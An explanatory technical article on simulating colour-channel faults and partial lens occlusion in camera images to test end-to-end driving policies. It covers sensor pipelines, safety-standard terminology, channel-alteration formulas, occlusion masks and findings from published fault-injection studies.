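# Colour-channel loss and partial occlusion in camera images: testing vision-based driving policies

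## Camera images, driving policies and the faults tested

A learned driving policy is a trained model that turns camera images, sometimes together with the car's speed or a route command, into steering, speed or a planned path. Colour-channel loss damages these images by removing or corrupting the red, green or blue values across the whole picture, while partial occlusion covers only one region. Engineers imitate both faults in software by fault injection, which means altering the image between the camera and the policy to see the effect. They compare the result with a clean run, which is the same test on unaltered images.

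Researchers can test a driving policy on altered camera images to measure how well it copes with a damaged camera or to investigate which image features it uses. The same altered image may work well for one purpose and badly for the other.

### From light to the policy's input

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) divides a vehicle camera into five parts: lens, camera body, Bayer filter, image sensor and image signal processor. The lens focuses light on the sensor, a silicon chip with a grid of millions of light receivers called photosites. Each photosite turns the photons that hit it into an electric charge, which a converter turns into a number. Photosites cannot distinguish colours, so the grid is covered by the Bayer filter, a mosaic of tiny colour filters that repeats a cell of two green filters, one red and one blue.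 Each photosite therefore measures only one of the three colours.

Each photosite records one colour, and the image signal processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values in a full-resolution image are therefore estimates. The processor also reduces noise, sharpens edges, corrects lens distortion and compresses the result. These steps can change how earlier damage appears in the image that reaches the policy. For example, one dead photosite can leave a small smudge of wrong colour, because demosaicing uses its value to estimate colours at neighbouring pixels.

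The output is an array of height × width × 3 numbers, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. Most policies need a smaller input, so software first crops, resizes and normalises the array. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, an NVIDIA steering network. DAVE-2 receives only a wide rectangle below the horizon, so mud that covered only the sky would not appear in its input. The rectangle is 66 pixels high and 200 wide, or 39,600 numbers across three channels, and shrinking a frame to that size can average away small specks.

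DAVE-2 also works on YUV planes, one for brightness (Y) and two for colour (U and V), in place of red, green and blue. Under the common BT.601 standard, brightness is a weighted sum:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

Losing red at the camera differs from blanking one YUV plane because it changes all three of the network's input planes. Y is calculated partly from red, and both colour planes depend on Y.

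Normalisation then rescales the numbers to a fixed range. In DAVE-2, the first layer does this and stays fixed during training. A typical rule maps 0–255 onto −1 to 1, so a black pixel becomes −1 and a mid-grey pixel becomes roughly 0. Black is an extreme input to such a network, so a tester has to record both the fill value (whatever replaces the removed pixels or channel) and the stage at which it was inserted.

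### Three kinds of driving policy

Self-driving cars conventionally use separate modules for perception, localisation, planning and control. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this design with end-to-end driving, in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions. When a modular system fails, an engineer can look for the module at fault. An end-to-end network has few intermediate outputs to inspect, which is a good reason to test it by changing its input. Most such networks learn by imitation, training on recorded images paired with an expert driver's actions.

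DAVE-2, the simplest case, takes one frame from a single front camera and outputs one number, the inverse turning radius 1/r. Bojarski's team chose 1/r over r because the turning radius is infinite when a car drives straight, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns. The network has about 250,000 parameters across a normalisation layer, five convolutional layers that scan the image for local patterns, and three fully connected layers that combine these patterns into the steering value. During data collection, two more cameras recorded views from either side of the centre, and the team paired these views with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* reports that on a typical drive in Monmouth County, New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns between roads.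 The idea goes back to ALVINN, a 1989 road-following network, and NVIDIA continued it as PilotNet, described in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020).

Some simulator agents predict waypoints, which are positions on the road ahead that the car should pass through. A separate controller converts these into steering, throttle and brake. Tampuu's survey describes how Chen and colleagues trained a vision-based agent of this kind. They first trained a "privileged" agent, which could read the exact road map, to imitate an expert autopilot. The privileged agent then supervised a second agent that worked from camera images. Supervising the second agent while it was driving greatly improved the vision-only model.

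Simulator agents often take a route command as well as camera images, because an image of a junction does not show which way to turn. *Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) describes two networks that output steering and acceleration but use the command differently. A branched network uses it to select one of several output layers, each specialised in one manoeuvre at a junction. A command-input network appends it to the image features. In the branched design, image damage could plausibly impair left turns but not right turns, so tests need to cover every command.

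Recent planners use several cameras at once. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends SparseDrive, a planner that takes images from six cameras. SparseDrive maintains a set of queries, which are learned lists of numbers that each represent a road user or a piece of the map, and refines them over time. It uses these queries to detect objects, predict their movement and plan the car's path. Planners of this type often also receive the car's speed and motion.

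These designs differ in what information they can still use when part of an image is lost. DAVE-2 has only the rest of the frame. A multi-camera planner may also have an overlapping view from another camera, a query carried over from earlier frames, or the car's speed. Speed input complicates testing because a car moving straight at 15 metres per second will usually be about 15 metres further along one second later, so a planner that receives it can produce a reasonable short path from a badly damaged image. Unchanged output is then weak evidence of how well the planner handled the image.

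### Channel faults, blocked lenses and hidden objects

A channel fault is the loss or corruption of the red, green or blue values across the whole image, for instance through a defect in the filter mosaic or the image processor. Let x(i, j, c) be the clean value at row i, column j and channel c, and let x′(i, j, c) be the altered value. Complete loss of channel k sets x′(i, j, k) to a fill value f for every row and column and leaves the other two channels unchanged.

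A partial occlusion is the covering or loss of some region while the rest stays intact, as when mud or ice sits on the lens. A mask m(i, j) between 0 and 1 describes it:

x′(i, j, c) = (1 − m(i, j)) · x(i, j, c) + m(i, j) · f(i, j, c)

The fill value replaces the picture where the mask value m is 1, and the picture stays the same where m is 0. Values in between produce a translucent smear. A severity level is a step on a scale of how strongly the tester applies either fault. The tester can raise the severity by, for example, enlarging the mask or making it more opaque.

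In driving research, "occlusion" can also mean that one object in the scene hides another, as when a parked van hides a pedestrian from a clean camera. Papais and colleagues found that about 30% of road users in nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, were fully unobservable at any one time. When a van blocks the view, the image is intact and the van itself is useful information, because a careful driver slows down beside it. The view past the van also changes as the car moves. Mud on the lens, by contrast, stays at the same place in the frame, hides road, vehicles and signs alike, and gives no clue to what lies behind it.

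BeyondSight keeps a record of road users after they vanish from view, and it raised the mean average precision for detecting hidden ones from 0 to 0.249, where the maximum is 1. Its memory might also help with a dirty lens, but the result does not establish that, because BeyondSight would have no earlier record of a pedestrian who enters the scene behind the mud.

### Fault, error and failure in the safety standards

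Road-vehicle engineers use these three words in a stricter sense. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, defines them in its 2018 vocabulary, which Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise:

- A fault is any abnormal condition that could make an item, or one of its elements, fail. (An item is, roughly, the complete vehicle function under analysis, and an element is a part of it.)
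- An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one.
- A failure is the termination of an intended behaviour because a fault has manifested itself.

Whether a problem is called a fault or a failure depends on the level of analysis. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), a failure at component level is a fault at item level. If a camera has a defective Bayer filter, for example, the defect is a fault, the wrong red values are errors, and the camera's inability to deliver a correct colour image is a failure. For the driving system, that camera failure is a fault, which may cause a wrong steering command and take the car out of its lane.

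Dirt on a lens does not fit the first step of this chain, because the electronics have not malfunctioned. The sensor measures the light that arrives, and the processor handles it as designed. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, so this case falls under a second standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022). It covers hazards that arise without the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. The standard defines a performance insufficiency as a limit of technical capability, and a triggering condition as the circumstance that turns this limit into hazardous behaviour. Here the dirt is the triggering condition, and the inability of the camera and policy to cope with it is the performance insufficiency. The standard mentions that a sensor blocked by ice can lead to hazardous behaviour, and it lists poor robustness to variations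 in sensor input among the causes it covers.

*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists weather, glare and electromagnetic interference as further triggering conditions. ISO 21448 also covers objects hidden in the scene, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The standard therefore applies to both a muddy lens and an object hidden behind a parked van, although the two need separate tests.

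The standards overlap somewhat. A table in ISO 21448 assigns the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including weather, to both. Ice can also crack a camera's housing, as Ceccarelli and Secci note, and that is a true hardware fault. Perception researchers mostly ignore the division. Possenti's group state that they use "fault" for external conditions too, and the terms "channel fault" and "fault injection" follow that looser usage. "Driving policy" also has two meanings. In ISO 21448 it means the strategy and rules that define acceptable actions for a vehicle, while in machine learning it means the trained model.

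### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the policy processes recorded images, and its output does not affect the next image. The tester compares each steering value or planned path with a reference, usually what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, in simulation or on a road, and its errors change what the camera records next. A one-degree steering error in one frame may disappear in the next, or it may carry the car towards the kerb, into views that never occurred in training. Tampuu and colleagues call this the distribution shift problem. Bojarski's team built a simulator that runs closed-loop tests with recorded video. It takes the network's steering command, computes where the car would now be, warps the next recorded frame to match that position and feeds it back to the network. If the virtual car strays more than one metre from the lane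 centre, the simulator counts an intervention and puts the car back. An open-loop test takes few resources and is exactly repeatable, but testers need a closed loop to see whether small errors die out or build up.

### Two questions that need different masks

A robustness test checks whether the car still drives safely under a given fault, while a reliance test checks whether the policy's output depends on a given feature. When Bojarski and colleagues displayed the activity in the first layers of DAVE-2, the outline of an unpaved road stood out clearly, although nobody had trained the network to detect road outlines. The display shows that those layers respond to the outline, but not how much the steering depends on it. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017) investigated that question for PilotNet.

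Mud on the lower left of a lens can obscure the left lane marking, which usually appears there. To imitate the mud in a robustness test, a mask needs an irregular outline, blurred edges and some translucency. It stays in one place in the frame throughout the drive and obscures whatever passes behind it, whether a lane marking, kerb or parked car. Ceccarelli and Secci took a similar approach, laying 36 different images of lens dirt over street scenes. In the test, the policy drives in a closed loop with the mask applied, and the tester records whether the car keeps its lane and avoids collisions.

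To test whether the policy uses the left marking, the tester needs a mask that no real camera would produce. The mask follows the painted line from frame to frame and replaces only the paint with matching asphalt, so the image still looks like an ordinary road. As a control, the tester applies a mask of the same size to bare asphalt beside the line. If steering changes when the line is hidden but not under the control mask, this is evidence that the policy relies on the line.

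Testing with the mud mask cannot show whether a policy relies on the left marking. A policy that never used the marking might still swerve because the brown blob makes the frame out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images in its training data. If a policy normally follows the left marking, it might still drive safely because the right marking remains visible. The asphalt mask is an equally poor test of safety on a muddy day, because it leaves the kerb and the parked car visible.

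## How to simulate the loss of a colour channel

One line of code can blank the red channel of an image, but most documented colour faults in cameras affect several channels at once, or only some rows of the picture. Blanking a channel is therefore often more useful for testing what a policy relies on than for imitating a damaged camera.

### What goes wrong in real cameras

If the red filters in a Bayer mosaic faded, the photosites beneath them would receive more light, because a red filter blocks green and blue. The red values would rise and follow the general brightness of the scene rather than fall to zero. If the whole mosaic stopped working, every photosite would measure unfiltered light. Ceccarelli and Secci expect wrong colours in that case, but illustrate it with a picture that has no colour.

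When demosaicing fails, each pixel has only one of its three colour values. The picture looks coarse and greenish, since half of the photosites record green. Ceccarelli and Secci imitate this by spreading every pixel over a 2 × 2 cell, which doubles the height and width of the image. Of the six object detectors they tested on these images, four scored zero, one crashed, and one located cars within the image almost as well as before. They attribute the failures to the larger image, so the result is little evidence of how losing colour affects detection. A simulated channel fault should leave the image size unchanged.

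Demosaicing can also run normally on misordered data. The simplest method, described in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), averages nearby readings of the same colour, weighted by distance. It works only if the processor matches each reading to the colour of its photosite, and a disturbance on the data line can break that match by upsetting the order of the readings.

The cable between sensor and processor picks up radio waves like an antenna. Jiang, Ji and colleagues, in *GlitchHiker*, exploited this to put coloured stripes into the images of eight off-the-shelf camera systems, from up to 30 centimetres away. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems*, explain how a stripe forms:

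1. The sensor sends the raw mosaic row by row, with each row in its own data packet.
2. Interference flips some of the bits in one packet. The processor discards that row and moves the next one up into its place.
3. Rows of the mosaic alternate between green–red and blue–green. After the shift, the processor treats a blue–green row as green–red, and the error continues down the image.
4. Demosaicing now puts green readings into the red and blue channels, and red and blue readings into the green channel. The affected rows turn purple.
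5. When the processor drops another row, the order becomes correct again and the stripe ends.

Two lost rows therefore make one stripe of wrong colours, unless the rows are adjacent, and then the colours stay correct. *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) notes that many commercial sensors discard damaged rows in this way.

Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, reproduce the stripes on ordinary colour images, without a raw file or a transmitter. They rebuild a mosaic from the image, exchange the red or blue values with green ones in the chosen rows, and run demosaicing again. In a uniform patch of colour, the result is roughly:

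R′ = G, G′ = (R + B)/2, B′ = G

A yellow lane line with the values (220, 190, 40) becomes (190, 130, 190), which is purple. To check the method, Liao's group compared it with real interference on 100 photographs at three strengths, using twelve object detectors. The loss of detection quality did not differ significantly between simulated and real interference, with p-values between 0.37 and 0.95. A test on twelve detectors could easily miss a moderate difference, so this result supports the simulation but doesn't prove that it is equivalent to real interference.

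The formula leaves a grey road at (100, 100, 100) unchanged because its three values are equal. In a real camera the road would probably turn purple too, since raw green readings are usually higher than red and blue until white balance evens them out. The simulation may therefore underestimate the effect on any policy that follows the road surface. Under severe simulated stripes in clear weather, the detection score of YOLOP, a road-scene network, fell from 0.755 to 0.255, while its score for marking out drivable road fell only from 0.913 to 0.807. The road's unchanged grey may explain part of this difference.

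Interference can also tint an image without removing any rows. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an 84.68 megahertz carrier wave to produce translucent red, green and blue bands. They changed the spacing of the bands by changing the frequency of the signal that modulated the carrier. Blending the image with a coloured pattern would imitate this effect better than swapping its channels.

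All this evidence comes from deliberate attacks at close range. In laboratory tests by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, 2026), the antenna was 5 to 20 centimetres from the equipment. Such experiments do not show how often a car's own electronics would cause the same damage.

Carmakers treat damaged data lines as a practical problem. In *How GM "breaks" camera streams on purpose to help build safer vehicles*, Rai (2026) describes a programmable chip that imitates a camera and sends faulty video to the car's computer. It can corrupt packets, drop or shorten lines, freeze frames, alter the stream of pixels and simulate a broken cable. Rai does not list the loss of a single colour, which is unsurprising because each packet carries a whole row of the mosaic, in which green readings alternate with red or blue ones.

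A fault across the whole image can arise more simply in software. The image library OpenCV stores colours in the order blue, green, red, whereas most other tools expect red, green, blue. If a programmer forgets to convert between them, red and blue are swapped in every frame. The instructions for *Python Image Failures*, the code that Secci and Ceccarelli published with their work, include a warning about this mistake. Yet even one of their own scripts loads an image with OpenCV and labels the third channel "Blue", although in OpenCV's order the third channel is red.

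### Cameras with a different kind of red channel

Many car cameras do not use the Bayer pattern. In a red-clear-clear-blue (RCCB) sensor, transparent filters replace the two green ones and let in more light. Imatest's *Detecting traffic lights with RCCB sensors* (2022) explains that the industry widely uses these sensors for their sensitivity and low noise, although they are worse at distinguishing colours. Other designs include red-clear-clear-green and a mosaic of red, yellow and cyan. According to *The GYYCy Color Filter Array* (2026), all such high-sensitivity automotive patterns keep the red filter because of red lights and signs, but they separate the colours of traffic lights and lane markers less well. Some cameras combine one red filter with three clear ones. They produce a grey image and a red reading, so they have no green or blue channel to remove.

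An RCCB camera has to calculate green. In a simplified model, a clear photosite measures C = R + G + B, and the processor recovers green by subtraction:

G = C − R − B

If the raw red reading drops to zero, the calculated green becomes G + R. The yellow line then has a green value of 410, which the processor cuts off at 255, and the grey road has a green value of 200 instead of 100. The fault therefore corrupts both red and green in the finished image. Setting only red to zero in that image would miss the error in green, so a tester who wants to imitate the hardware fault has to start from the raw mosaic.

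Imatest also describes a real image in which red and yellow had become indistinguishable because the red channel was saturated, meaning stuck at its maximum. Imatest could not tell whether this happened at capture or in later processing, such as the step that converts the sensor's colours to standard ones. The case is a good reason to test a channel at 255 as well as at 0.

### Eight ways to alter a channel

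The table below compares the usual operations, using a yellow line (220, 190, 40) on a grey road (100, 100, 100) as the example. The last column gives the difference in brightness (Y) between line and road.

| Operation | Formula | Line | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | | (220, 190, 40) | (100, 100, 100) | 82 |
| Set red to 0 | R′ = 0 | (0, 190, 40) | (0, 100, 100) | 46 |
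| Set red to 255 | R′ = 255 | (255, 190, 40) | (255, 100, 100) | 46 |
| Blend red halfway to 0 | R′ = 0.5 · 0 + 0.5R | (110, 190, 40) | (50, 100, 100) | 64 |
| Replace red by its mean, here 110 | R′ = 110 | (110, 190, 40) | (110, 100, 100) | 46 |
| Replace red by the other two | R′ = (G + B)/2 | (115, 190, 40) | (100, 100, 100) | 50 |
| Swap red and blue | R′ = B, B′ = R | (40, 190, 220) | (100, 100, 100) | 49 |
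| Invert red | R′ = 255 − R | (35, 190, 40) | (155, 100, 100) | 10 |
| Convert to grey | R′ = G′ = B′ = Y | (182, 182, 182) | (100, 100, 100) | 82 |

**Constant fills.** Setting red to 0, to 255 or to its mean removes the detail the red channel recorded about the scene. The brightness difference between line and road is 46 in all three cases, because a constant adds the same amount to both. With red at 0, the road turns cyan and the line is 1.66 times as bright as the road. With red at 255, the road turns a strong pink and the ratio falls to 1.31. The mean gives the mildest tint. A tester can calculate it from each image or from the whole training set, but a per-image mean still carries a little information, such as whether the scene is a red sunset.

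Blending moves every value in the channel towards a target using v′ = αa + (1 − α)v, where v is the clean value, a is the target (0 to darken, 255 to lighten) and α runs from 0 to 1. Severity increases with α, so a test might use α = 0.02, 0.2, 0.5, 0.65 and 1. Blending multiplies every difference within the channel by 1 − α, but it destroys little information until α is close to 1. At α = 0.65 the channel still has about 90 distinct levels out of 256, which a network could in principle stretch back. If steering fails at this α, the policy is probably sensitive to unfamiliar values, since most of the information is still there.

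Replacing the red channel with the average of green and blue changes coloured objects but leaves grey ones, including asphalt, concrete and white paint, exactly as they were. A red light at (230, 40, 40) becomes dark grey. This is often the best choice for a reliance test because the picture still looks like an ordinary road.

**Swapping and inverting.** Swapping two channels or inverting one loses no information, since repeating the operation restores the image, but it can still disrupt a policy badly. Inverting red reduces the brightness difference to 10, compared with 46 when red is missing, because the difference in the inverted red counteracts the difference in green. A drop in performance after a swap therefore shows that the policy depends on the usual arrangement of colours, not that it lacked information.

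Gradually swapping the red and blue channels makes a poor severity scale because the most information is lost in the middle of the scale. Halfway between the original and the swapped image, both channels equal (R + B)/2, so the difference between them is lost. The full swap preserves that difference.

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, use the name "false color" for swapping, inverting and averaging channels. A result under that name is hard to interpret without the formula, because averaging destroys information and the other two do not. They set their severity levels by eye, increasing each effect until they could no longer understand the scene and then dividing the range below that point into five equal steps. A person can therefore still understand the scene at every level, but level 3 of one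 effect may be harder for a network than level 3 of another.

### Which channel carries the lane line

The clean brightness difference is a sum of three terms, one for each channel:

0.299 × (220 − 100) + 0.587 × (190 − 100) + 0.114 × (40 − 100) = 35.9 + 52.8 − 6.8 ≈ 82

Removing a channel deletes its term. The difference falls to 46 without red and 29 without green, but rises to 89 without blue. The line has less blue than the road, so the blue term was reducing the contrast.

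A driving policy needs its blue channel to distinguish yellow paint from white. A white line at (220, 220, 220) differs from the yellow line at (220, 190, 40) by 180 in blue but only 30 in green. With blue set to 0, the two lines become (220, 220, 0) and (220, 190, 0), and both look yellow. On roads where yellow paint divides opposing traffic, the difference between yellow and white can matter more than the contrast between paint and asphalt.

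Brightness is also only one way to combine the channels. DAVE-2 receives it directly as its Y plane, but a network that takes red, green and blue learns its own weights and may give blue far more than 0.114. The calculation describes only the information available in the image, and measuring steering errors is the only way to find out how much each loss harms a given policy.

### Two greys that look alike

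"Remove the colour" can mean several different calculations. The usual greyscale conversion uses the weighted brightness Y. Some programs instead convert the image to HSV (hue, saturation, value), set the saturation to 0 and convert back. In HSV, value and saturation are

V = max(R, G, B), S = (V − min(R, G, B))/V

When a pixel is converted from HSV back to RGB, each colour channel equals V · (1 − kS), where k depends on the hue and lies between 0 and 1. Setting S to 0 therefore makes all three channels equal to V, the largest of the pixel's original RGB values.

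The yellow line therefore becomes a grey of 220, compared with 182 under weighted brightness. The road is 100 in both versions, so the difference between line and road grows from 82 to 120. The two methods differ far more for strong colours. A pure blue at (0, 0, 200) becomes a light grey of 200 in the HSV version and an almost black 23 in the weighted one. A policy might miss a blue road sign in the weighted grey but detect it easily in the HSV grey.

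Lambertenghi and colleagues list greyscale conversion and saturation changes as separate operations, and they change saturation through the S channel of HSV. They spell out HSV as "Hue, Saturation, Lightness", but lightness belongs to HSL, a related system. In HSL, setting saturation to zero produces a grey of (max + min)/2, which would turn the yellow line into a grey of 130 and leave a difference of only 30.

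### Why zero can mean black or average

Instead of mapping values onto −1 to 1, normalisation often subtracts a mean μ from each channel and divides by a standard deviation σ:

z = (v/255 − μ)/σ

Many networks normalise images with constants from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where red has μ = 0.485 and σ = 0.229. A black fill, with a raw red value of 0, then becomes −0.485/0.229 ≈ −2.1, the lowest value possible. If the tester instead writes 0 after normalisation, the raw value is 0.485 × 255 ≈ 124, the average red of the ImageNet photographs. Both fills appear in the code as "set the channel to zero".

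Each filter in the network's first layer multiplies the values in a small patch of the image by learned weights and adds up the results. If one channel has the constant value z everywhere, it contributes z times the sum of the filter's weights for that channel. The channel therefore contributes nothing when z = 0, but z = −2.1 adds the same offset to the filter's output at every position. This offset is small for a filter that detects edges, because its positive and negative weights nearly cancel. It can be large for a filter that responds to patches of red, and later layers then have to process values that may never have occurred in training.

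A robustness test should fill the channel with the value the faulty camera would deliver, often raw 0 or 255, before any preprocessing. For a test of how much the policy relies on the channel, a normalised 0 or the average of the other two channels interferes less with the rest of the image. Running both kinds of fill takes little extra work and helps explain a change in steering. If steering changes when the red channel is filled with raw 0 but not with the average of green and blue, the policy was probably reacting more to the unusual values than to the missing red.

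### The "no Bayer filter" fault

The fault that Ceccarelli and Secci call "no Bayer filter" shows how much can depend on a formula. Their text describes an image without colour, made with the standard brightness weights. Their table of implementation details instead describes multiplying all pixels by the factor [0.2989, 0.5870, 0.1140]. Read literally, that scales each channel separately:

(R′, G′, B′) = (0.2989R, 0.5870G, 0.1140B)

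The yellow line becomes (66, 112, 5) and the road (30, 59, 11), so the whole picture is dark and green rather than grey. The brightness difference between the line and the road halves from 82 to 41.

The published code matches the text rather than the table. One script in *Python Image Failures* calculates a true weighted grey as the weighted sum of the three values, and returns one number per pixel. A second script uses a ready-made greyscale conversion and returns two numbers per pixel, grey and opacity. Most networks expect three, so the user has to copy the grey value into three channels, which neither script does.

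This uncertainty affects how the results can be interpreted. Under "no Bayer filter", most of the six detectors fell below 10% average precision, from between 86% and 90% on clean images, and one failed to run. Ceccarelli and Secci attribute the drop to the removal of colour and note that none of the detectors had trained on altered colours. If the images were really grey, the detectors relied on colour to a remarkable degree. If the images were dark and green, or had the wrong number of channels, the drop would be weak evidence about the effect of losing colour. The same doubt applies to the simulated drives that used this fault.

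A tester can check which operation the pipeline applies by sending one known pixel through it and printing the pixel's value just before normalisation. If (220, 190, 40) comes out as (182, 182, 182), the operation is a weighted grey. A result of (66, 112, 5) means channel scaling, (220, 220, 220) means zero saturation in HSV, and (40, 190, 220) means that red and blue are swapped.

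## How to simulate a partly blocked image

How a blockage looks depends mainly on where it occurs between the scene and the policy. A car camera focuses on the distant road, so mud just in front of the lens appears as a soft smear. A dead photosite or a lost row of data leaves a sharp mark because it affects the image after the lens has formed it.

### From cause to mask

A simple lens model gives an idea of how soft the smear is. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 6 mm and an opening 3 mm wide, focuses far away, and sits 30 mm behind a dirty windscreen. The edge of a dirt patch then spreads across a strip of the sensor whose width is

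opening × focal length / distance = 3 × 6 / 30 = 0.6 mm

With photosites 0.003 mm wide, the strip covers 200 photosites, or about 80 pixels after software shrinks the image from 1,920 to 800 pixels wide.

The same geometry makes small specks look translucent. Light from a distant point enters the lens as a beam as wide as its opening. An opaque speck 1 mm across blocks at most (1/3)², or about 11%, of a 3 mm beam, so it appears as a faint smudge. A solid black dot in the simulated image would greatly exaggerate its effect.

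Ceccarelli and Secci describe most of the causes in this table, which pairs each one with a suitable mask.

| Cause | Look | Change over time | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt or mud on the glass | Soft edge; specks translucent, thick patches opaque | Stays until someone cleans it | Blurred random blobs or a picture overlay |
| Ice | Soft edge, translucent to opaque, sometimes over the whole lens | Stays, then melts | Picture overlay |
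| Condensation | Haze and halos without a clear edge | Forms and clears gradually | Faint overlay plus blur |
| Raindrops | Small spots that bend light | Stay, run or vanish under a wiper | Overlay plus local distortion |
| Cracked glass | Thin, blurred, translucent lines | Stays | Physics-based crack |
| Dust on the sensor | Small, mostly round shadows, clearest on light colours | Stays | Small, faint blobs |
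| Dead pixels | Sharp dots, dark or bright | Stay | Single pixels |
| Frame cut off in transmission | Sharp, straight edge; opaque | Can change with every frame | Missing rows or a missing rectangle |

The cause of the blockage also affects how long the mask should last. Dirt inside the lens looks much like dirt on the outside, but wiping the front glass does not remove it. If a test includes lens cleaning, a mask that simulates internal dirt should therefore remain after the cleaning.

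Blending a fill value over the image works for mud, but not for everything in the table. Raindrops and cracks bend light, so a covered pixel shows another part of the scene. A tester can imitate this by copying pixels from elsewhere:

x′(i, j, c) = x(i + u, j + v, c)

Here u and v are the vertical and horizontal shifts, which vary across the drop or crack.

When the image processor drops a damaged row, the rows below it shift up. To simulate this, the tester has to delete the row and add a new one at the bottom, because painting the row black would leave the other rows in place.

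### Rectangles, blobs and picture overlays

Early tests used simple shapes. *DeepXplore* (2017) describes a program that searches for inputs on which similar networks disagree, and applies it to three steering networks based on DAVE-2, among others. The program imitated a blocked camera with one small rectangle and lens dirt with many tiny black ones. It could place them anywhere, and it chose how to change the image using the networks' gradients, which measure how the output responds to each pixel. Such a search can find a harmful mask, but it can't measure how often real dirt would cause the same error. The hard-edged rectangles also look more like lost blocks of data than dirt.

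In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) tested openpilot, a driver-assistance program that steers and controls speed on some ordinary cars. They imitated mud or snow on the camera by adding dark circles at random positions, with radii from 5 to 50 pixels. They then softened the circles with a Gaussian blur, a smoothing filter, with a width σ of 7 pixels.

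The blur changes small circles far more than large ones. If a circle of radius r is fully opaque before blurring, the opacity at its centre afterwards is

1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²)

After blurring, the opacity at the centre of a blob is 0.23 for a radius of 5 pixels and 0.98 for a radius of 20. The smallest blobs are therefore faint smudges, and the larger ones are nearly black in the middle. This resembles real specks, but changing the radius changes both area and opacity. To separate the two effects, a tester has to set the opacity after blurring.

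Ceccarelli and Secci laid ready-made pictures over the image instead. Besides their 36 dirt pictures, they used 16 of scratched lenses, five of rain, four of ice and three of condensation. Such pictures can have a natural texture that drawn circles lack, but the result can depend heavily on which picture is used. The object detector FastBox had an average precision of about 87% on clean images, 78% to 87% with the dirt pictures, and 38% to 87% with the rain pictures. A tester who tried only one rain picture could have concluded that rain was harmless or that it more than halved the detector's precision. Ceccarelli and Secci's simulated drives used only one picture for each of these causes, so the drives are weak evidence about rain or ice in general.

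### Growing a crack in simulated glass

A library of pictures runs out quickly, especially for cracked glass. Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari, in *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras*, published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, report that they could not find enough real pictures and therefore simulated the breakage. Their program works as follows:

1. It scatters 10,000 points at random over a flat sheet and joins them into a mesh of triangles.
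2. It picks a random impact point and direction and applies a force. The glass breaks there if the stress exceeds the critical stress divided by a safety factor.
3. It passes the stress along the edges of the mesh. At each step it compares the total stress on the two sides of a possible crack line, and the crack continues on the side with more.
4. When the stress reaches a lower threshold, the crack stops growing. The program links the stressed points with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of edges that connects them all, and combines this with the path of the stress.
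5. It calculates how brightly each crack reflects the light, blurs the cracks because the glass is out of focus, and lays them over the image.

Generating one pattern takes about 1.6 seconds. Prabhakar's group estimated that the closest existing simulator takes about 20 hours, which would be too slow for making thousands of masks.

To check the result, they compared 10,000 simulated cracks with 10,000 images made by shifting, flipping and cropping 65 stock pictures of broken glass. They laid both sets over street scenes from the KITTI collection and scored the object detector YOLOv8 only on objects behind the cracks. For trucks, average precision fell by similar amounts, from 12.4% to 3.6% with the stock pictures and to 3.8% with the simulated cracks. For pedestrians, however, it rose from 25.6% to 69.7% with the stock pictures and fell to 17.8% with the simulated cracks.

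A crack can apparently help a detector by adding a clear edge. In an outdoor test with a coin-sized windscreen crack, the detector's confidence score for a car rose from 0.75 to 0.92 in one case, but in others the detector missed cars or reported ones that were not there. The opposite results for pedestrians still mean that testers cannot yet use simulated cracks instead of real ones to measure the size of an effect.

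Prabhakar and colleagues compared the two sets of crack patterns using K–L divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. The divergence was 0.36, compared with 2.43 between street scenes and pictures of cats, so the two sets are similar by this measure. Yet they affected pedestrian detection in opposite ways, so similar image statistics do not guarantee a similar effect. The group tested only object detectors, not driving policies, and the program's force and threshold, 500 and 300 "units", are not calibrated to any real windscreen.

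### The Possenti toolkit

Individual experiments tend to come with their own code and their own idea of "severe". Possenti and colleagues tried to bring some order to this with a taxonomy of sensor faults and an open-source toolkit that applies them to recorded data. The toolkit has 94 routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar (laser scanners) and 26 for radar. They fall into five categories according to the root cause. For cameras, the numbers are:

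- hardware, such as a broken lens or dead pixels: 15
- environment, such as rain, ice or a dirty protective window: 13
- calibration, such as a wrongly corrected lens distortion: 4
- software inside the sensor, such as lost image data: 6
- combinations, such as a broken lens with condensation: 3

The data-loss routine, unlike some of the others, removes part of the image. It can delete rows or blocks, or cut the frame short. In the example from Possenti's group, the lower half of the picture is missing.

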